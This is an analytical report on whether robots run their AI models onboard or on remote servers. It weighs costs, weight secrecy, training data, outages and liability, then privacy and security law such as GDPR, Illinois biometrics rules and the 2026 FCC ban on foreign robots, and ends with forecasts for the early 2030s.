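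Google sells a model for each location. The original Gemini Robotics ran partly on the robot and partly in the cloud, as Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, confirmed in The Verge's *Google DeepMind’s optimized AI model runs directly on robots*. In July 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced a planning model that can follow video and coordinate several robots. Developers reach it through Google's hosted API (iClarified, *Google DeepMind Launches Gemini Robotics ER 2 With Multi-Robot Collaboration*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* presents a VLA for robots that must work without an internet connection. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer flagship VLA as Google's most capable. Google may have split it between robot and cloud differently from the original Gemini Robotics.

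| Company and model | Where it runs | What still works offline |
|---|---|---|
| Figure, Helix | Onboard | All three layers |
| Physical Intelligence, π0.7 | Off the robot, on one H100 | The rest of the current action chunk |
| Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5 | Wherever the user chooses | Everything, if onboard |
| Google, original Gemini Robotics | Mostly cloud, with a small part onboard | At most the movement under way |
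| Google, Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Cloud | Any separate action layer on the robot, but no new plans |
| Google, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Onboard | The whole VLA |
| Nvidia, GR00T | Wherever the user chooses, since Nvidia publishes the weights | Everything, if onboard |
| Nvidia, DreamZero | Off the robot, on two GB200s | The rest of a 1.6-second chunk |

The last column is inferred from each robot's design, not from tests with the network disconnected. Any robot may also have a local routine for stopping safely.

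Tesla, 1X, Unitree and AgiBot also put computers in their robots, but some of their models may run elsewhere. In 2022 Tesla presented an Optimus prototype with one of its car chips in the torso. 1X said in 2025 that Redwood, a small model for its NEO home robot, ran on the robot's own graphics processor. Unitree offers a research version of its G1 humanoid with a Jetson Orin computer on which buyers can install their own software. AgiBot has published the weights of its GO-1 model, so users can also choose where to run it. This information dates from 2025 or earlier, and any of the four companies may have added remote models since.

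### Recurring fees

A company that hosts the model can earn money for as long as the robots work, because it can charge for each request and cut off customers who don't pay.

A company that makes the whole robot can get the same steady income with an onboard model. Sacra's *Figure's Helix Threatens Model Layer*, a piece of investor research, describes a business that charges one monthly price for the robot and its model. When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, it offered the robot for $20,000 or $499 a month. Recurring fees are therefore a strong reason to host a model mainly when a company, like Physical Intelligence, has no robot to lease.

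### Keeping the weights secret

π0.7 has 5 billion parameters, so at 16-bit precision its weights take up 10 GB and would fit on a cheap USB stick. A rival who extracted them from one robot could run the model indefinitely without paying for the data and training behind it. If the model stays in a data center, customers never hold a copy.

Makers can protect onboard weights by encrypting them and storing the key in the robot's chip, which releases it only to approved software. *Nvidia deepens humanoid robotics role with Unitree and Cosmos 3* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia was adding secure computing to its robot hardware by June 2026. These protections make theft harder, but a thief who owns the robot can spend months trying to break them in private.

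Google's terms fit this motive, although the company hasn't given it as the reason. Any developer can apply to use ER 2 through the API, while only a select group of testers can use the onboard model, according to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). Physical Intelligence likewise gives away the weights of older models and hosts its newest ones.

Figure takes a bigger risk of theft by putting its best model, Helix, in every robot, but a stolen copy would be less useful than a copy of Physical Intelligence's π0.7. Figure trained Helix for one body, with cameras in its palms and touch sensors that can detect a force of three grams, while Physical Intelligence trains its models to work on many robots.

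Hosting doesn't prevent imitation either. A customer could record the images its robots send and the movement commands they receive, then train its own model on those pairs. That takes far more work than copying a file, and the new model would probably be good only at the customer's own tasks.

### Training data from customers

Physical Intelligence says it opened the API partly to learn from how it is used. A hosted service receives pictures of real workplaces with every request, and customers who want a better model also upload demonstrations.

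But collecting data requires uploads, not remote inference. A robot can run its model onboard, save its recordings and send them overnight. In Pohland and colleagues' tests, compressed video from three cameras took 12 megabits a second. Over a 16-hour working day that comes to:

12 megabits/s × 57,600 s = 691,200 megabits, or about 86 GB

Uploading a robot's full day of data during its eight idle hours would require 24 megabits per second. If the robot saved only the 5% of its day when something went wrong, it would have 4.3 GB to upload, and a slow connection would be enough. The upload could arrive an hour late without causing problems.

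According to Sacra, Figure runs its Helix model onboard, sends updates to its robots over the air, and improves the model with recordings from homes and from a long deployment at BMW.

Much of Figure's data comes from people rather than robots. The company studies how people do chores, using videos they upload through its Index platform. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reports 37.5 million videos, 210,000 weekly uploaders and 81 minutes of new training data every second, equivalent to 4,860 cameras recording day and night. Figure had built 1,000 of its Figure 03 robots by then. Even if each had recorded one stream nonstop, people would have supplied almost five times as much data.

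The human recordings seem to improve performance a great deal. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Helix 2.5 completed 56% of its trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, while a version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. These results come from Figure itself and cover tasks such as folding towels and making beds. They weaken the argument that a company has to host its model to get enough data, though recordings of people can't show how a particular robot hand fails.

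The customer may also refuse to share its data. *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, an October 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, quotes an engineer who uses the name Gashero. He says that a robot company's recordings, failures and working procedures are often its most valuable assets. If the company uploads them and the provider trains on them, it helps improve a model that also serves its competitors. So the customers with the most useful data have the strongest reason to keep it to themselves, and a provider that wants their business may have to promise not to train on it.

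### Updates and outages

A hosted service can replace its model quickly. On Modal's servers, a new version of a Physical Intelligence model loads in under 30 seconds, according to daily.dev's *physical intelligence runs real time remote inference for robotic control on modal*. The company can also expand to another region by renting processors there, without shipping hardware.

A 10 GB onboard model would take about 27 minutes to download at 50 megabits a second. That delay hardly matters for a robot that gets a new model once a month and can download it while charging. It matters much more to engineers who try several versions in a day, which may be why Physical Intelligence uses remote inference so heavily for its own evaluations.

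Some customers won't want instant updates. A factory that has spent weeks checking that a robot handles parts correctly would have to check again after the model changes, because a version that is better on average can be worse at one task. The provider could keep old versions running for such customers, but it would then have more models to maintain, and fewer robots would share the model on each server.

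Outages also affect a hosted fleet differently. Suppose a service works 99.9% of the time. A robot on duty for 4,800 hours a year would lose:

4,800 h × 0.1% = 4.8 hours a year

An onboard computer that breaks once in five years and takes a day to replace would cause a similar loss. But the onboard computers in a fleet of 1,000 robots mostly fail one at a time, and the factory can work around a missing robot, whereas a shared service failure stops all 1,000 at once. Local network problems add more interruptions, and Physical Intelligence acknowledges that some of its early API customers had them. If the secondhand account of Sunday's reasons is right, the company moved to an onboard model because uptime mattered more than the convenience of a server.

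### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Suppose a robot drops a box on a worker's foot. If one company built both the robot and its model, the customer knows whom to ask for compensation. If the model came from an outside provider, the customer may not know, because the cause could be the gripper, the customer's own training recordings, the provider's original model or a late reply from the server.

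A provider that hosts a robot's model would have records of the images it received and the movement commands it sent back, which could clear it of blame or prove it was at fault. Hosting also involves the provider in every movement, which gives a cautious company a reason to hand over a finished model and let the customer run it.

According to 钛媒体, customers prefer to pay for a definite result, and a provider that supplies only logs and test scores leaves them with the risk. They want the provider to help with acceptance tests, with returning to an earlier version after a failure, and with compensation. These demands conflict with rapid updates, because a provider that guarantees the robot's work will be reluctant to change a model that has already passed its tests.

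### Selling chips and cloud capacity

Nvidia earns money wherever the model runs, because it sells both Jetson modules and data center processors. It has a reason to favour the data center, because its margin is higher on those processors. DreamZero, which uses two GB200s, creates demand for them. Publishing GR00T's weights also helps Nvidia sell Jetsons, because it gives robot makers a model to run on them.

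Google and Microsoft rent out cloud capacity, so they earn money when a robot's AI runs in their data centers instead of onboard. Chiam and colleagues expect Google and Nvidia to keep the heaviest part of their models in the cloud, with a small model on the robot for safety and low-level control. They expect smaller builders such as Dyna and Sunday to start with onboard models for narrow jobs and later adopt whichever mix of onboard and cloud models performs best.

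Nearly every company that recommends where robots should run their AI has something to sell there. Companies that supply robot parts tend to argue for onboard computing. Arm's *Building the systems behind the next generation of intelligent robots* argues for putting inference, planning, control and safety together inside the machine, and Arm licenses the processor designs that would coordinate them. The engineering reasons may still be good, since motor control needs predictable timing.

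Google's onboard vision-language-action (VLA) model is better evidence of what customers need than its cloud products are, because a company that profits from cloud computing would have little reason to build a model that runs without it unless enough customers needed one.

### People who take over from a distance

Some robot companies employ people to control robots remotely when the model can't do a task. At a Tesla event in October 2024, people remotely assisted Optimus robots that served drinks and talked to guests. 1X offered NEO's first buyers help from its employees, who could guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do alone.

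A robot operated remotely by a person needs a live connection even if all its models run onboard. The operator has to see what is happening and send commands without much delay, so the robot can't just store its video and upload it overnight. The connection may also have to carry more data than it would for a remote model, because a person needs continuous video to judge movement, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) can manage with a few images a second.

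A simple formula gives the average number of operators at work:

operators = robots × requests for help per hour × hours per request

If 100 robots each need help twice an hour for three minutes, the company needs 10 operators on average, plus spare staff for busy moments. At $15 an hour per operator, help costs $1.50 per robot per hour. The onboard T5000 in the factory example costs about 24 cents per hour of work, including electricity and batteries.

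In this example, a robot maker would save more by reducing requests for help than by saving on chips. Running DreamZero on a shared server would cost about 71 cents an hour more than the T5000, but it would roughly break even if it halved the need for operators, which would save 75 cents an hour. The wage and the number of requests are assumptions, and nobody has published figures showing whether a larger model would halve that need.

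Operators also produce training data, because each time they help a robot, they create a recording of how to get out of a situation the model couldn't handle. If the model learns from these recordings, robots should need help less often, and the live connection to operators should matter less each year. Until then, a robot that runs its AI onboard but depends on operators will keep working during an outage only until it reaches a problem it can't handle alone.

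### Can a hosted robot model make money?

Physical Intelligence's API has started an argument over whether robot makers will pay for a hosted model in the long run. The company argues that each application, such as warehouse work or surgery, "requires an entire company", and that few such companies could also develop a leading model. It says many of the components they would need are unsolved research problems. A shared model would spare them most of that work.

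Its early customers offer some support. Almond, a small San Francisco company that makes a two-armed robot, used the API for four days to train the robot to smooth the edges of spacers that go into the same type of robot. Li (2026) argues in *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？* ("Has Embodied Intelligence Reached Its API Moment Too?") that some models can now transfer to new robot bodies and, within limits, adapt to new tasks. Without that ability, the provider of a hosted model would have to start afresh with each customer.

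Investors seem interested. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that by late October the company was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, nearly double the figure from earlier in the year. The sources said that the API had made the deal more attractive and that the company had no revenue. The API had opened only two weeks earlier, so the lack of revenue is weak evidence of whether customers will pay for it.

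The sceptics mostly accept that robot makers will try the service. Jiabin, an entrepreneur in Singapore, told 钛媒体 he expects them to pay for tests that show what their hardware can do with a better model. But he doubts that the businesses buying the robots will accept a permanent extra fee, especially in China, where relatively low wages mean a robot saves less by replacing a worker.

Computing costs don't have to make that fee high. In the factory example, a shared server running π0 cost about $3,100 per robot over 24,000 hours, or 13 cents an hour. Newer models and rented processors would cost more, but still far less than most wages. However, the fee also has to pay for developing the model. Physical Intelligence hasn't published a price, so outsiders can't calculate whether a typical customer would save money.

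Other objections concern control. Many factories, shops and government customers in China won't let data leave their premises, so they would want the model on their own servers or robots. Large robot makers may prefer to develop their own models, as Figure does. Sacra argues that a model bundled with the robot and trained on its mistakes leaves little room for an outside supplier. A standard API also lets a customer train two competing models on the same recordings, compare them on the same robot, and use the result to bargain over price.

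Skild AI, which also makes software for other companies' robots, said in September that its annualized revenue had passed $100 million. So customers are paying outside suppliers, though the figure doesn't show how much of the software runs on remote servers. The number of robots involved can still be small. Robot.com is developing a model for its wheeled humanoid with Physical Intelligence, and in June 2026 it had fewer than 40 of the machines at about a dozen customers.

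Chen Xiangyu, a robotics researcher also interviewed by 钛媒体, compares Physical Intelligence to Momenta, a Chinese company that sells driving software to several carmakers and builds no cars. The comparison supports the idea of an independent model supplier, but not one that hosts its models, because Momenta's software runs on a computer in the car. Physical Intelligence could host its models while customers develop their robots, then license local copies for the robots that go into service. It would give up some control over its weights, but it could sell to customers who will never send their data to a cloud.

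## Do privacy and security laws push the computing onto the robot?

Privacy laws mostly don't force home robots to run their AI onboard. They make it more expensive to send video from inside a home to a server, but they rarely forbid it, though people often claim they do. Security laws mainly cover who built the robot and whether its maker fixes flaws, and neither depends on where the model runs.

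Suppose the robot that fetches the cup works for a family in Lyon. Its cameras record the parents, their children and anyone who visits. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out that robots raise more concern about unauthorised data collection than fixed cameras do, because robots move around and carry many kinds of sensors.

### One robot, three destinations for its video

The main privacy law in Lyon is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. The maker's duties depend on where the video goes:

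| Where the video goes | What the maker has to do |
|---|---|
| Nowhere: it stays on the robot | Very little, if the maker never receives any of it |
| A server in France or elsewhere in the EU | Have a legal ground for each use, inform people, secure the video, delete it when it is no longer needed, and report serious leaks within 72 hours |
| A country whose privacy protection the EU has approved | All of the above, and tell people that the data goes abroad |
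| Any other country | All of the above, and usually sign standard contract clauses and assess whether local law undermines them |

The family has almost no duties in the first case, because the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities. But in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Czech homeowner's security camera fell outside an earlier version of this exemption because the camera also filmed the street. A robot that films the street while taking out the bins could raise the same problem. A hotel or care home can't use the exemption, even if its robots do all their computing onboard.

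When the video goes to a server, the maker has a harder time legally justifying the processing of visitors' images than the family's. It can rely on its contract with the parents to run the robot for them, but a visiting plumber has signed nothing. The maker would probably have to argue that it has a legitimate interest in processing the plumber's image and that the plumber's privacy doesn't outweigh that interest.

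Moving the server from France to Germany changes little, because the GDPR bars EU countries from restricting the flow of personal data between them on privacy grounds. Moving it to the United States can also be fairly simple, because the EU has approved transfers to American companies that join the Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld that approval in September 2025.

Transferring data to China is much harder. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not shown that European users' data was properly protected when staff in China accessed it remotely. So storing a robot's video in France doesn't avoid the rules on transfers if an engineer in Shenzhen can open it to investigate a fault. The same problem arises if the maker employs people abroad to take control when the robot gets stuck.

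### Does the maker need to send it?

The best legal argument for onboard processing is the GDPR's data minimisation rule, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. In Pohland and colleagues' handover test, a Thor chip on the robot did as well as a cloud processor. If the robot can do the job with its own chip, a regulator could argue that sending pictures of the kitchen elsewhere isn't necessary.

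A maker could reply that its purpose is to offer a better model than any robot can carry. The DPO Centre's *Article 25* explains that Article 25 of the GDPR also lets companies take account of ["the state of the art" and "the cost of implementation"] when they design safeguards. A regulator probably wouldn't demand that a maker add a $5,000 module to a $2,000 robot. But both replies get weaker as onboard chips become cheaper and more capable, so the legal pressure could grow even if the law doesn't change.

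Cars are the nearest precedent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021). According to Morrison Foerster's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Connected Vehicles*, companies should process raw data inside the vehicle as much as possible and otherwise consider anonymising it or replacing the details that identify people. In a May summary, the EDPB (2026) still tells companies to prefer local processing. This is advice on how to comply with the law, and it allows companies to process data on a server.

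A robot maker could comply with a privacy law by splitting the computing between the robot and a data center. A small onboard model might blur faces before any picture leaves the house, or send the planner in the data center a list of objects instead of a picture. The planner would then have less information about the room, so the robot might do its job less well.

The EDPB also treats a connected car as "terminal equipment", a legal category that includes phones and computers and would almost certainly include a home robot with an internet connection. Petitjean's *Connected mobility EDPB launches consultation on its guidelines*, an article on the 2020 draft, explains that companies need a user's consent to take data from such equipment unless they need the data to provide a specific service. So a robot's maker could probably send a picture to its server to find the dirty cup without separate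 consent, but would need consent to take pictures for training its next model. This makes the rule a bigger obstacle to collecting training data than to remote inference.

EU law may also become more permissive. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks up the GDPR with changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. One would confirm that companies can rely on their legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, with some safeguards.

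### Robots that recognise faces

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but some states restrict biometric data, such as measurements of a person's face. Illinois has the strictest law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a company to get written consent before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over a reckless or intentional one. Texas and Washington also have biometric laws, but leave enforcement to the state's attorney general. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle a case about face recognition in photos.

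A robot that only looks for cups may avoid these laws wherever its model runs, because ordinary photographs don't count as biometric identifiers in Illinois. But where the model runs can matter a great deal if the robot can tell a grandmother from a babysitter, because that requires measuring their faces. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim about Apple's face and fingerprint locks because the data stayed on users' own devices and under their control. Two years earlier, a federal judge had let a claim about face recognition in Apple's Photos app go ahead, although that data was also on users' devices. The plaintiffs in that case said users couldn't turn the feature off.

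Onboard processing is a legal advantage in Illinois, especially if the owner controls the face data. But to get that advantage, the maker only has to keep face recognition onboard, which a small model can do. The robot's planner could still run in a data center.

### Sending data to and from China

China has stricter rules on exporting personal data. Depending on the amount and type of data, a company may need a standard contract, a certificate or a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Under rules from March 2024, a company generally needs the security assessment once it has exported sensitive data about 10,000 people since the start of the year. Sensitive data includes biometrics and any personal information about children under 14. If all the video from a home counted as sensitive, a foreign maker would reach the limit quickly:

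10,000 people ÷ 2.6 people per household = about 3,800 homes

The maker could avoid the export rules by renting a server in China, so for most robots these rules are a reason to choose a local data center, not necessarily an onboard chip. China's 2021 rules on car data come closer to favouring onboard processing. Like the EDPB, Chinese regulators tell carmakers to process data inside the vehicle unless they really need to send it out.

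The United States restricts transfers in the other direction. Since April 2025 the Justice Department has prohibited or restricted deals that give companies in China and five other countries access to bulk sensitive data about Americans, including biometric data on more than 1,000 people. Selling them the data is illegal, but an American robot maker that meets federal security requirements can still hire a Chinese cloud company to process it.

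### The cost of compliance, and Amazon's choice

Much of the cost of complying with these laws is fixed, so it matters most to small companies. Suppose lawyers, assessments and audits for remote processing cost a maker $500,000 a year. That is $50 a year per robot for a fleet of 10,000, but $1,000 for a fleet of 500. A T4000 module costs about $660 a year in the factory example, so compliance alone could make remote processing more expensive than an onboard chip for the small fleet but not for the large one. A maker with onboard models would still have some of these costs if it collected recordings for training.

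Amazon's smart speakers are a good test of how much privacy law constrains a large company. Owners of three Echo models in the US could once choose a setting, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", that made the speaker turn their speech into text itself and send Amazon only the text. Amazon removed the setting on 28 March 2025 and told customers that new generative AI features for its Alexa assistant relied on the processing power of its cloud. The speakers now send Amazon recordings of all requests, although users can choose not to have them saved.

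Amazon had a working product that processed speech locally, and it dropped local processing to offer a larger model. The setting had only ever been available in the US, so European customers' recordings were already going to the cloud under the GDPR. When US authorities acted against Amazon over Alexa in 2023, they accused it of keeping children's recordings for too long. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and delete some of the data, but it didn't have to process speech locally.

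Regulators could reasonably ask for more protection with a home robot than with an Echo, because an Echo is supposed to send audio only after someone says its wake word, whereas a robot might send pictures for as long as it works. Still, the Alexa case makes it seem unlikely that existing law requires onboard processing for every device in the home.

### A law that keeps robots connected

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of connected products, gives makers a reason to keep their robots online. From December 2027, a maker selling a new robot in the EU will have to fix its security flaws for as long as people can be expected to use it, normally at least five years. Where appropriate, the robot must install security updates automatically unless the user opts out.

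Since 11 September 2026 makers have also had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They have 24 hours to send a first warning, 72 hours to send more detail, and 14 days after a fix becomes available to send a final report.

None of this requires remote inference, because a robot can get its updates over an occasional connection. The Act even adds to the cost of running a model remotely. If a robot can't perform one of its functions without a server that its maker designed, the server counts as part of the product and must meet the same security requirements. Makers must also protect a product's essential functions during an attack, which is easier if the robot has a local fallback.

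### The US ban on new foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses a national security risk (*Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, 2026). Equipment on the list can't get new FCC authorisations, which most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them in the US.

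ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) describes China as the main target, but the ban applies to robots from every foreign country. It covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. That includes humanoids, robot dogs, delivery robots and most robot vacuums. Cars, medical devices and fixed factory arms are exempt. The FCC had already listed foreign drones in December 2025 and foreign consumer routers in March 2026, and it added internet-connected power inverters the same day as robots.

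A robot assembled in the US also counts as foreign if US-made components make up 65% or less of its total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029 (Cleary Trade Watch, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List*, 2026).

Under the ban, shops can keep selling robot models that the FCC has already authorised, and owners can keep using theirs, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Makers of new models can apply for an exemption from the Department of War, the current name for the Defense Department, until 1 January 2028.

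The FCC acted on a determination by a group of federal agencies convened by the White House. The agencies warned that other countries could cut off the supply of robots and parts, and that attackers could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to spy on Americans. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* lists the incidents the agencies cited. In early 2026 a flaw in one type of robot exposed live camera feeds, microphone audio and floor plans from thousands of homes. Another flaw let attackers take over certain humanoids and scan for others nearby, which could have let an attack spread from robot to robot. Researchers also found an apparent backdoor in Chinese robot dogs in 2025.

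### Would onboard processing satisfy the US government?

Running its AI onboard wouldn't get a foreign robot off the FCC's Covered List. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* quotes the definition, which includes robots with control software "running either locally or remotely". The robot must also have a part that can connect to a network at 200 kilobits a second or more, but the connection can be wired, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, mobile or satellite. A foreign robot that runs all its AI onboard and uses Wi-Fi only for updates is therefore covered.

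Removing every connection of that speed would take a robot outside the definition, but that isn't practical for most makers. The speed limit is also a poor test of privacy, because a link just below it would be too slow to control an arm but easily fast enough to spy on a home. Jiang and colleagues' three compressed camera images total about 46 kilobytes, so such a link could send a new set every two seconds.

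Onboard processing would not fully address the agencies' concerns either. Less video would routinely leave the home, so less could leak from a maker's servers. But an attacker who took over the robot's connection could still switch on the cameras or move the arms, and the risk to the supply of parts would be the same.

*The Robot Is Not the Problem* (2026), published by the US infrastructure policy group AII before the robot ban, argued that the risk depends on what a robot does and where its data goes, not on who built it. But the ban's coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from, as Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes. So the ban would not cover an American-made robot that sent video to a server in China, though the Justice Department's data rules might restrict it. A Japanese robot that sent no video would need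 an exemption. Unitree's assurance that its robots' data stays in the US doesn't affect whether the ban covers them.

Applicants for an exemption must disclose any foreign government influence and name whoever is responsible for software updates, so The Decoder slightly overstates the case when it reports, citing The Verge, that the process includes no security questions. But Steptoe's list of the required information includes nothing about where the robot's AI runs or where its video goes.

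If anything, the ban slightly favours remote computing. Suppose an American company builds a humanoid from components that cost $30,000. The foreign components must cost less than 35% of that, or $10,500. A $5,000 Thor module would probably count as foreign, since its chip comes from Taiwan. It would use nearly half of the allowance, and two-thirds of the smaller one that applies from 2029. A processor in a data center wouldn't count because it isn't a component of the robot.

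Foreign robots already on sale have a similar problem. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows, until at least January 2029, software updates that protect consumers, including those that fix flaws or keep the robot working. Sidley says the waiver doesn't cover hardware changes, so a maker might need separate permission to fit a faster onboard computer. Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the FCC first gave such permission for a robot in October. Without that permission, the maker could still offer a larger model by running it on a server.

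## What split is likely by the early 2030s?

By the early 2030s, most robots with large AI models will probably compute their movements onboard, and many will get their plans from a server. Whether that counts as mostly onboard or mostly remote depends on what is measured.

### Decisions or computing?

Suppose a robot carries a model with 3 billion parameters, which processes 800 tokens (mostly pieces of camera images) ten times a second. Every ten seconds the robot also sends 2,000 tokens to a remote planner, a sparse model that uses 200 billion parameters at a time. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition:

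onboard: 2 × 3 billion × 800 × 10 runs a second = 48 trillion operations a second

remote: 2 × 200 billion × 2,000 × 0.1 runs a second = 80 trillion operations a second

In ten seconds, the onboard model runs 100 times and the planner runs once. If each run counts as a decision, the robot makes about 99% of its decisions onboard. But the planner does 80 of every 128 operations, so about 62% of the computing is remote.

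The share of decisions barely changes with the details of the example, while the share of computing changes a great deal:

| Version of the example | Decisions made onboard | Computing done remotely |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 99% | 62% |
| The planner runs every 30 seconds | 99.7% | 36% |
| The onboard model runs 3 times a second, about as often as π0.7 | 97% | 85% |

Neither measure shows how much the robot depends on its connection. If the connection drops, the robot in the example can still finish its current subtask, but a robot that gets its movements from a server soon stops.

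Some robots won't use a remote planner at all. If every robot runs the onboard model from the example but only some use the planner, half of all the computing is remote when:

80 trillion × share using the planner = 48 trillion, so the share is 60%

Remote computing could therefore make up less than half of the total even if most robots used a remote planner.

### Cars that drive themselves and ask people for help

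Self-driving cars are a close precedent, because they already run large models in machines that move among people. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with a fast part that combines data from cameras, lidar and radar, and a slow part that handles rare situations. The slow part is a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini. For example, it can prompt the car to turn around if a vehicle ahead is on fire, even though the lane is clear.

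This resembles the division between an action layer and a planning layer, but Waymo runs the slow part in the car rather than in a data center. Its full-size models are too big for a car, so it distils them into smaller ones with the same basic structure that run onboard in real time. A separate onboard system checks each path before the car follows it. Robot makers could do the same, giving robots much of a large model's skill without a live link to it.

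Waymo's cars do get advice from people over a live link. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 people were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. A car sends them a question when it is unsure, and it can reject the answer. The typical one-way delay is 150 ms to staff in the US and 250 ms to staff abroad. Waymo also reports more than 400,000 rides a week, which puts a limit on how much help each ride can get:

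70 people × 168 hours a week ÷ 400,000 rides = 0.029 hours, or 1.8 minutes

The true average must be lower, since nobody answers questions every minute of a shift. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, covers seven self-driving companies. All of them use remote helpers, but none would disclose how often. Tesla's helpers can even drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Several companies said their cars will often pull over if they can't reach a helper in time. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left some of Waymo's cars stalled in the road.

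Cars have more reason than most robots to keep their models onboard. At 30 mph, a car would travel 3.7 metres during the 273 ms wait for a distant server over 4G, whereas a kitchen robot can usually stop and wait. An electric car's battery also stores dozens of times as much energy as a humanoid's, so a powerful computer hardly affects its range. Driving is hard, but it is a single job, while a household robot may get requests its maker never thought of, which makes a large planner more useful.

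### Phones and smart speakers

Apple runs some of its AI on the device and sends the hardest requests to data centers. The larger of the two on-device language models it announced in June 2026 has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The device keeps the full model in flash storage, which is cheap but slow, and loads only the parts each request needs. Apple's most capable model, which handles complex reasoning and tasks that involve using other software, runs on Nvidia processors in Google's data centers.

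A robot's planner could use flash storage in a similar way, keeping one set of parts loaded for a whole subtask, so that a robot with little memory could hold a larger planner. The phone precedent mostly supports a hybrid, but it offers little evidence about the action layer. A person can wait a few seconds for a phone to reply, whereas a robot could drop what it is holding if a reply doesn't arrive.

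Better chips in devices don't guarantee that AI will move onto those devices. *Agents at the Edge* (Mainelli and Ma, 2026), a set of slides from the market research firm IDC, concludes that the first wave of AI hardware in devices "didn't shift much inference from the cloud". Software developers made little use of the new chips, the expected savings didn't appear, and cloud models remained far better. Robot makers usually choose both the chip and the software, so they are less likely to leave a chip unused. But if cloud models remain far better at planning, robot makers will have the same reason to use them.

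A company can also move processing off devices it has already sold, as Amazon did with its Echo speakers. Shibu (2025) reported in *Amazon Is Ending an Important Privacy Feature for Alexa Echo Devices* that owners who had chosen local processing got about two weeks' notice by email. Amazon then automatically switched them to a setting that deletes recordings after the cloud has processed them, according to ChannelNews' *Amazon Discontinues Local Voice Processing for Echo Devices*. A robot maker could make a similar change with a software update, so the chips in robots sold before 2030 won't fully determine where those robots run their AI in 2033.

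The comparison has limits, because speech needs much less bandwidth than video. Uncompressed speech recorded at 16,000 samples a second takes about 0.26 megabits a second, while compressed video from the three cameras in Pohland and colleagues' tests takes 12. Losing the connection can also be more dangerous for a robot, which might be holding a pan of hot water, than for an Echo, which just fails to answer a question.

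### Drones under jamming

Ukraine's attack drones show how quickly AI can move onboard when the connection is the main weakness. Russian jamming can cut a drone off from its operator before it reaches its target. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes small models that run on cheap onboard chips and guide the drone without a stable link. These models raised the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to 70–80%, and a target that had taken eight or nine drones often needed only one or two.

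These figures draw on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone manufacturers, who have a product to sell. Some of the gain came from relying less on the operator's skill, so removing the link doesn't account for all of it.

The speed of adoption is clearer. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range drones got AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and that drones attacking supply lines up to about 150 miles behind the front followed in 2026.

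The precedent from Ukraine fits best where a robot has a narrow job and a poor connection, such as inspecting pipes in a mine. Few civilian robots will face deliberate jamming, and tracking a truck takes a much smaller model than tidying a kitchen. CSIS found that even in Ukraine, people still made the decision to attack, so onboard guidance had replaced only the operator's steering.

### What forecasters expect

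Chiam and colleagues say a "cascade" is inevitable, with some robots running their AI onboard and others relying on data centers. They argue that the more general a robot's job is, the more planning it needs. A robot that repeats one task needs little planning, so its whole model can fit onboard. A robot that moves to whichever station has fallen behind, or takes on unfamiliar work, needs a large planner, which they expect to run on data center processors. They think these flexible robots are the larger market, and compare their value to that of multi-skilled workers in Toyota's production system.

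That is a good guide to which robots will use remote models, but the claim that a mix is "inevitable" is weak. A mix already exists, and the claim would hold whether 5% or 95% of robots used data centers. Their argument also assumes that larger robot models will keep getting better, which they admit is an open question because robot data is scarce and expensive to collect.

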